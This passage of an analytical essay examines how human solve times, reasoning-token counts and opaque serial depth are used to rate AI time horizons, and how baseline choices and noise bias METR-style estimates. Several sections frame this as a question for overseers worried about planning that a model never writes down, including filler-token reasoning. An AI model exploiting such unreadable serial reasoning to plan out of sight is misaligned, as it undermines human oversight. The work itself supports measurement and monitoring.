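The same questions could be hard for people and models even if they don't do similar work on them. People were right 82.5% of the time on the story questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. A question with two plausible explanations will slow anyone down, even if it doesn't take more steps to answer.

Both measures also reflect total work, whether or not the steps depend on each other. Suppose a list gives the manager of each of 40 employees. One question asks who is eight levels above Ann, and another asks how many of eight named people report to Raj. Both need eight lookups. At two seconds each, a person takes about 16 seconds either way, and a model that writes out every lookup produces about the same number of tokens. But in the first question each lookup depends on the previous one, while in the second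 a network can do all eight at once and then count. Human time and token count would agree, but neither would show this difference in serial work.

Pairs of this kind would make a good test. If chained and unchained versions differ only in answer-only accuracy, the agreement between seconds and tokens reflects the amount of work and gives little information about its order. Kurtulush found that answer-only accuracy falls as the number of dependent steps rises, which suggests that the versions would differ in that measure.

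Another test removes the written reasoning. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks, with settings from no reasoning trace to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, though people take longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the training data paired hard problems with long solutions, so models reproduce those lengths without needing them.

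For answer-only responses, the result without a reasoning trace matters more than the dispute about human likeness. Unless the model moved its reasoning into the visible answer, it solved most of the problems it could solve on those five tasks with little or no writing, so the number of tokens it normally writes is a poor guide to how much serial work it needs to write down.

Hu and Wang defend the correlation with four contrasts in arithmetic: subtraction against addition, carrying against not carrying, three numbers against two, and two digits against one. Models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. However, an extra number or digit also lengthens the question, so a model would write more just by restating it. Carrying is a cleaner contrast. It reliably slowed people when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger of the two models tested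 also wrote reliably more when carrying in digits. This is decent evidence that token counts respond to something about the calculation. The correlations also stayed the same when Hu and Wang varied the effort setting, but this was a weak test because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote.

Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. People's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, as the section on ARC puzzles described. The models' successful attempts were about a third shorter than their failed ones, so their ratio of successful to failed length was about half that for people. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this compares different models, and a better model may simply write less. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones when Wang analysed each model separately,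 but each model made only five to eight errors.

Human response times and models' reasoning token counts both depend partly on a decision about when to stop. A model that answers in a single forward pass makes no such decision, because it runs every question through the same layers.

According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied to their critics that the alignment holds for what a system achieves with limited resources and need not extend to its algorithm. That claim is defensible, but an overseer would need a stronger one to convert human seconds into steps.

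### A hundred steps and sixty-two layers

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the brain relies on a huge number of neurons working in parallel. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can do complicated things, such as recognising an object, in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do them in fewer than about a hundred consecutive steps. No conventional computer program of the time could do anything comparable in a hundred instructions.

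The argument fits a forward pass well. Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model, has 62 layers. If one layer corresponds to one neural step of 5 milliseconds, a forward pass is equivalent to about 0.3 seconds of human thought, roughly the length of a glance.

The case against rating answer-only responses in human time is that a person who works on a problem for a minute has time for about 12,000 neural steps in a row. A model that answers one-minute questions in a single pass can't have done what the person did in that minute, and describing this as a "one-minute horizon" encourages people to imagine that it did.

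The conversion depends on what counts as a neural step, though. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper limit for Gemma 3 27B is 11,662 elementary operations in a row, or about 190 per layer. If a step is one operation rather than one layer, a forward pass corresponds to 58 seconds instead of a glance. Nobody has a good reason to equate a neuron's response with either, so the hundred-step argument can't establish how much human time the limit of a forward pass represents.

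### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid counting layers because it is unclear what should count as one. The figure of 11,662 is based on what they call opaque serial depth, the chain of operations between two points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are tokens, so the chain runs through one forward pass.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, counting operations done in a row. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which makes two. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (one), adds the products in pairs (two), and applies the function (one), which makes four. The output unit does the same without the function, which makes three.

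Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations of the network as built. Their figures are therefore upper bounds, and the true depth may be much lower.

For Gemma 3 27B with a text of *T* tokens, the bound is

$$11322 + 20\log_2 T$$

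Doubling the text adds only 20 operations. In the longer of the two pencil problems compared earlier, the extra text adds about 20 × log₂(200/60) ≈ 35 operations to a chain of more than 11,000, or 0.3%.

The bound also depends on a judgment about what people can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a stretch of text at once and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 if the intermediate rounds are unreadable, 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If they are readable, the ratio is 1.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that depth would have no limit if a model carried a memory of unreadable activations from one query to the next.

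Opaque serial depth is easier for overseers to obtain than human solve times, because it can be calculated from a model's architecture without recruiting solvers. But it measures models, not problems, so a bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 doesn't show whether the model can multiply 23 by 17 in one pass. Under widely believed conjectures, certain kinds of planning need long chains of sequential steps however many processors share the work, so a shallow network should struggle with them. These results concern problems that grow without limit, though, and may not apply to a question small enough for a person to answer in ten seconds.

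### Shortcuts and recall

A network may be able to solve a problem in fewer sequential steps than a person. To find who is eight levels above Ann, it could first find everyone's manager's manager at once. Combining those results gives the person four levels above each employee, and combining them again gives the person eight levels above. That takes three rounds, while a person needs eight lookups in a row. A trained language model may not have learned this method, but it shows that a problem can require fewer sequential steps than a person takes. Models can also recall answers that most people calculate, just as some people know 23 × 17 by heart.

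These possibilities mean that a minute of human work may shrink enough for a model to do it in one pass. They don't make human time a better measure of what happened inside the model, because a model could correctly answer a question that takes a person a minute by using a long internal chain of steps, by finding a shortcut, or by having seen the question in training.

Critics have also raised a more general doubt about whether time is a common unit of difficulty at all. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a forum post about METR's measurements, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and argues that it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. A commenter thought it natural for machines and people to differ here, because working memory limits people on many intellectual tasks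 and so predicts how well they do, but it would predict little about minds that had plenty of it. This applies even more to short problems. People spend much of the ten seconds they need for 23 × 17 holding 230 in mind, which may be easy for a network.

Another commenter replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity and needs no theory behind it. On this view, human time is a good yardstick if models succeed less often on questions that take people longer, whatever the reason. The post concedes that strange proxies sometimes work.

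That holds only while the mix of questions stays the same. Suppose a set of questions that each take people ten seconds is half scanning a list for a name and half working through a chain of sums. A model gets 90% of the scans and 10% of the chains right without writing out any reasoning. It scores 50% overall, so its horizon is 10 seconds. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier, its horizon is about 2 minutes on the scans and 0.8 seconds on the chains. If the set had four chains for every scan, the same model would score 26% and its horizon would fall to 3 seconds, even though the human times were unchanged.

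Prediction is enough for someone who wants to know how a model will do on more questions from the same set. But an overseer who worries about planning that a model doesn't write down needs to know about the reasoning chains themselves, and for that purpose the 10-second figure is wrong by a factor of nearly 13.

### Counting tokens or steps instead

Researchers could rate questions by how many tokens a reasoning model writes to solve them. This costs little and needs no human baseliners, but the count depends heavily on the method. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model that reasoned at length used 743,956 tokens on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and solved 34.8%. When it skipped the long reasoning and made several short attempts, with a program to check them, it solved 36.4% of the same problems with 190,349 tokens, about a quarter as many.

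The content of the tokens may also matter less than their number suggests. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an experiment in which replacing correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt performance on a formal reasoning task, and another in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. If so, the token count measures how many extra passes the model had, which is relevant to serial work, but not how many reasoning steps it carried out.

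Training also changes the token counts. Hu and Wang cite a study in which smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The average correlation between token counts and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, although the text still looked like reasoning.

A more useful token measure would be the smallest number of tokens a model must write to reliably get a question right. That number is zero if the model can answer immediately, even if it would normally write many tokens first. But the number depends on the model, so researchers would have to measure it again for each new model, and it would change as models improved.

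Counting the dependent steps in a problem comes closest to what answer-only tests are meant to measure. A researcher can write questions with two, four or eight steps without timing anyone, but it is hard to decide what counts as a step. The usual method for 23 × 17 has a chain of three dependent steps if 20 × 7 counts as one, while repeated addition has a longer chain. The count depends on the method, and a model may use a different one.

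Most questions don't have a countable number of steps. For example, there is no clear step count for working out that Alec's phone rang during the performance, but people can be timed on that question as easily as on a sum. For questions with countable steps, researchers could report both the step count and the human solve time, and fit METR's curve with each. If a model's answer-only success still falls with the number of steps among questions that take people equally long, human solve time doesn't fully capture how hard the questions are for the model.

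## How the choice of baseline changes a measured time horizon

Researchers obtain short solve times in at least eight ways, which differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

| Case | What the clock covers | Solvers | Baselines per problem | Observed or estimated | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's questions of 1–30 seconds | From after the general instructions until the solver chooses an answer | METR staff | 3 or 4 | Observed | Dropped |
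| Keystroke-Level Model | No clock; an analyst adds up standard times | An imagined expert | None | Estimated | Assumed not to happen |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Time spent on a test grid, including drawing | 407 members of the public | About 7 | Observed | Medians published with and without them |
| Examination questions | From the question appearing to the response | Examination candidates | Often thousands | Observed | Kept, with rapid guesses flagged |
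| Contest mathematics | Kwa's own attempts (MATH); a share of the time limit (AIME) | One METR researcher; an imagined contestant | One or none | Both | Counted through success rates |
| Terminal commands | Not stated | One software engineer; winning teams for long tasks | One or none | Mostly estimated | Not stated |
| Mental arithmetic | From the sum appearing to the answer | Children or students | 91 students, six times each, in one experiment | Observed | Rare |
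| Comparison with reasoning tokens | Response time for each question | 24 to 310 people per task, ARC aside | Varies by task | Observed | Compared with successes for ARC |

A "30-second problem" from one row may be a 10-second or a two-minute problem by the rules of another.

### Eight invented attempts at one problem

The solve times below are invented. Eight people attempt the same problem, and each also spends 20 seconds reading instructions and submitting an answer.

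| Solver | Time spent solving | Time on the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled 1 | 10 s | 30 s | Solved |
| Skilled 2 | 15 s | 35 s | Solved |
| Skilled 3 | 20 s | 40 s | Solved |
| Skilled 4 | 30 s | 50 s | Gave up |
| Ordinary 1 | 30 s | 50 s | Solved |
| Ordinary 2 | 45 s | 65 s | Solved |
| Ordinary 3 | 80 s | 100 s | Solved |
| Ordinary 4 | 120 s | 140 s | Gave up |

Researchers could publish any of these ratings for the problem:

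| Clock | Average | Failures | Solvers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes overhead | Ordinary mean | Dropped | All | 53 s |
| Solving only | Ordinary mean | Dropped | All | 33 s |
| Solving only | Geometric mean | Dropped | All | 26 s |
| Solving only | Total time per success | Counted | All | 58 s |
| Solving only | Geometric mean | Dropped | Skilled | 14 s |
| Solving only | Geometric mean | Dropped | Ordinary | 48 s |

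Removing the overhead takes 20 seconds off the rating, and switching to the geometric mean takes off another 7. The ordinary mean is 27% higher than the geometric mean here, close to the 25% that Kwa gives for METR's data. The choice of average also matters outside time horizons. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses a trial of developers working with and without AI, and finds that the same data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours".

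Counting the failures raises the rating from 26 to 58 seconds. The higher figure is the success-adjusted time, which divides the 350 seconds the eight people spent solving by the six solutions they produced. Survival analysis counts a failure only as evidence that the person needed longer. If solve times are lognormal, it puts the typical time at about 38 seconds.

Failed attempts can greatly shorten a measured human time horizon. Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to METR's own baseliners the same way as to models, and the horizon came out at about 1.5 hours. We might expect about 8 hours, since the baseliners were paid for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low because many of the failures came from their payment scheme.

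The ordinary solvers' rating is 3.3 times the skilled solvers'. Kwa and colleagues also re-rated METR's tasks by the fastest baseliner and then by the slowest, and report that their results were largely robust to such changes. That finding mainly concerns the trend, and the rating of a single problem can still change a lot.

The effects of these choices also add up. Using ordinary solvers, including overhead and counting failures gives a rating of 118 seconds, which is eight times the lowest in the table, or three doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates a doubling time of about four months since 2024, so the choice of baseline could change a measured time horizon by as much as a year of AI progress does.

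### When every time is wrong by the same factor

Suppose that every recorded time is *k* times the true one, so that *t′* = *kt*. Substituting *t* = *t′*/*k* into METR's curve gives

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t' + \ln k)\big) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln (kh) - \ln t')\big)$$

If every human solve time *h* is recorded as *kh*, the curve's slope is unchanged and every horizon is *k* times too long. If one model's true horizon is 10 seconds and a later model's is 160 seconds, a factor of 3 turns them into 30 and 480 seconds. The ratio is still 16, or four doublings over the same period, so the doubling time is the same.

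An error of this kind shifts forecasts only moderately. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1's horizon of 39 minutes with a doubling time of 218 days, and projected a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by one doubling time, or 0.6 years. Making the doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

### When every time includes the same overhead

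If every time includes a fixed overhead *c*, a problem that takes *h* seconds to solve gets a recorded time of *h* + *c*. The model still solves half of such problems, so its horizon reads as about *h* + *c*. (The fitted value can differ a little, because adding a constant distorts the shape of the curve.) With an overhead of 20 seconds:

| True horizon | Recorded horizon | True doublings since the row above | Recorded doublings |
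|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 30 s | | |
| 160 s | 180 s | 4 | 2.6 |
| 2,560 s | 2,580 s | 4 | 3.8 |

If the true horizon doubles every four months, the recorded doubling time is 6.2 months in the first period and 4.2 in the second. Growth therefore seems to speed up, although the true rate is constant. Subtracting too much overhead has the opposite effect. If a researcher subtracts 5 seconds too many, true horizons of 10 and 160 seconds are recorded as 5 and 155, which is about five doublings instead of four.

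Overhead also makes weak models look more consistent. METR's average slope is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 0.87 on the natural-log scale, close to the 0.86 estimated earlier. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 seconds has an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds. Including the overhead raises the measured horizons to 30 and 22 seconds, which reduces the ratio between them from 5 to 1.4.

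METR's human solve times exclude time spent on general instructions for the shortest questions but include it for longer tasks. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is based on the shortest questions, while GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes depends heavily on the longer tasks. If, for illustration, 2 of GPT-4's 3.5 minutes were overhead, the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be 5.5 doublings instead of 6.7. The growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, would be 8.9 doublings instead of 7.7. Overhead in the longer tasks could therefore be hiding some of the acceleration in METR's trend.

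### When the error depends on the length of the problem

Other errors grow or shrink with the length of the problem. A simple way to describe them is

$$t' = a\,t^{\gamma}$$

On a logarithmic scale, a γ above 1 stretches the distances between problems, and a γ below 1 shrinks them. The horizon *h* becomes *ah*^γ, which multiplies the number of doublings by γ and divides the doubling time by γ. For the terminal commands, the guessed times lay half as far from the anchor as they should have, so γ was 0.5 and four doublings became two.

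SWE-bench Verified is an opposite case. Its easiest repairs were estimated to take 3.9 minutes and those in the one-to-four-hour group 120 minutes, but contractors took 32.9 and 131.6 minutes. The two groups are 31 times apart in estimated time and 4 times apart in recorded time, so γ ≈ ln 31 / ln 4 ≈ 2.5. Dividing METR's doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models by 2.5 gives 58 days, and Kwa and colleagues found about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The recorded times come from only six repairs, and the benchmarks differ in other ways, but the error in the estimates is large enough to explain the whole difference between 143 and 70 days.

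Counting failed attempts also stretches the time scale, because people fail hard problems more often. For AIME, Kwa assumed success rates from 98% on the first problem to 10% on the last. Dividing solve times by these rates leaves the first problem at about 4.9 minutes but raises the last from 24 minutes to four hours. Moving the horizon from the first problem to the last therefore takes 2.3 doublings without the adjustment and 5.6 with it.

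In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa argues that errors of this kind hardly affect METR's doubling time, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000. If the error grows steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of 2 on the longest, it adds one doubling to a scale of about 13, so the doubling time changes by less than 8%. Problems that run from 10 to 160 seconds span only four doublings, so an error that grows to the same factor of 2 over that range changes their doubling time by 20 to 25%. Kwa also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that, because most of METR's longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their estimated times could distort the measured acceleration in progress in 2025.

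The link between human time and difficulty may also bend without any error in γ. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks, allowing any relationship in which difficulty never falls as human time rises. Difficulty for AI models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They assume that METR measured the human times well, but this range includes the 5-to-15-minute tasks with heavy overhead in METR's recordings, so overhead may partly explain why difficulty rose so little.

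### METR's test of random noise

Kwa and colleagues tested how noise in the baselines affects their estimate of when AI would reach a one-month horizon. They multiplied every task's time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times, recalculated the date, and repeated this 10,000 times. Kwa describes the effect on the results as minimal.

The test covers errors that are independent from task to task, such as one baseliner having a bad day, but not errors that tasks share, such as overhead, an unusually fast group of solvers or leaving out everyone who gave up. The test also added noise to times that were already noisy, so it can't show what horizon error-free times would have given.

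METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's tasks have only an expert's estimate. In a forum comment, Korenblit, a data science student, reports that METR's repeated baselines contain more extreme times than a lognormal distribution predicts.

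Random errors in recorded solve times can bias a measured time horizon even when they are as likely to be too high as too low. The problems with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times came out too long by chance, so a strong model seems to solve longer problems than it does. METR estimated a noise-free result by adding more noise to its data and extrapolating backwards. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though the estimate is very uncertain, and the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. METR treated its shortest questions as free of noise, so the correction doesn't show how noise affects problems that take seconds.

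For a benchmark of short problems, the bias can be much larger. If the logarithms of the true times follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, a difference between two recorded log times reflects on average only a fraction *b* of that difference in the true ones:

$$b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

This fraction is standard in statistics, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies it to METR's data. On a logarithmic scale, a horizon then reads as 1/*b* times too far from the middle of the benchmark. Suppose that the problems typically take 40 seconds and that τ is 0.8, so about two-thirds take between 18 and 89 seconds. METR's figure for a single attempt is σ = 0.78. Two models have true horizons of 20 and 80 seconds, which is two doublings:

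| Baselines per problem | *b* | Horizons read as | Recorded doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 10 s and 155 s | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 17 s and 94 s | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 20 s and 82 s | 2.1 |

With one baseline per problem, noise alone makes progress look almost twice as fast. Across METR's full range of task lengths, *b* would be above 0.9 even with single baselines, which helps explain why METR's noise test found so little effect. That test's result doesn't carry over to a set of one-minute problems.

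The source of the noise also matters. If a researcher assigns every problem in a group the group's typical time, the true times scatter around the assigned one, which statisticians call Berkson error. This error flattens the curve but doesn't move the 50% point, so the table above doesn't apply.

Noise in task times can't explain every flat curve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on labour-market tasks, found a slope of 0.27, much flatter than METR's 1.08. When the study simulated noisy task times, the slope fell to 0.27 only if the typical time was wrong by a factor of 5.5, which the study calls implausibly large.

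A few badly rated short problems can also affect the horizon of a strong model. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was better, because removing the unexpected failures made the fitted curve steeper. A hard problem mistakenly rated as short produces the same kind of unexpected failure.

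### Errors that more solvers would reduce

If the researcher in the invented example had timed 8,000 people, in the same proportions as the original eight, the standard error of the geometric mean would have fallen from about 36% to 1%, but every rating would have stayed the same, from 14 seconds to 118. Timing more solvers reduces the effect of chance in who attempts a problem, and the bias this causes in a narrow benchmark.

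Adding more solvers of the same kind doesn't fix the other errors. Thousands of METR employees would still be faster than typical developers, and thousands of contractors would still spend time on the instructions. If slow people give up after a minute, a larger sample only gives a more precise time for the people who kept going. Fixing these errors takes a different group of people, a different way of timing them or a longer time limit.

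Kwa and colleagues also tested two versions of a METR task in which the solver searches a set of files for a fact in a report. The second version had meaningless file and folder names and a vaguer prompt. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file used "ARA", and guessed. Timing more people would have made both human times more precise, but the version that took people longer would still have been easier for o1.
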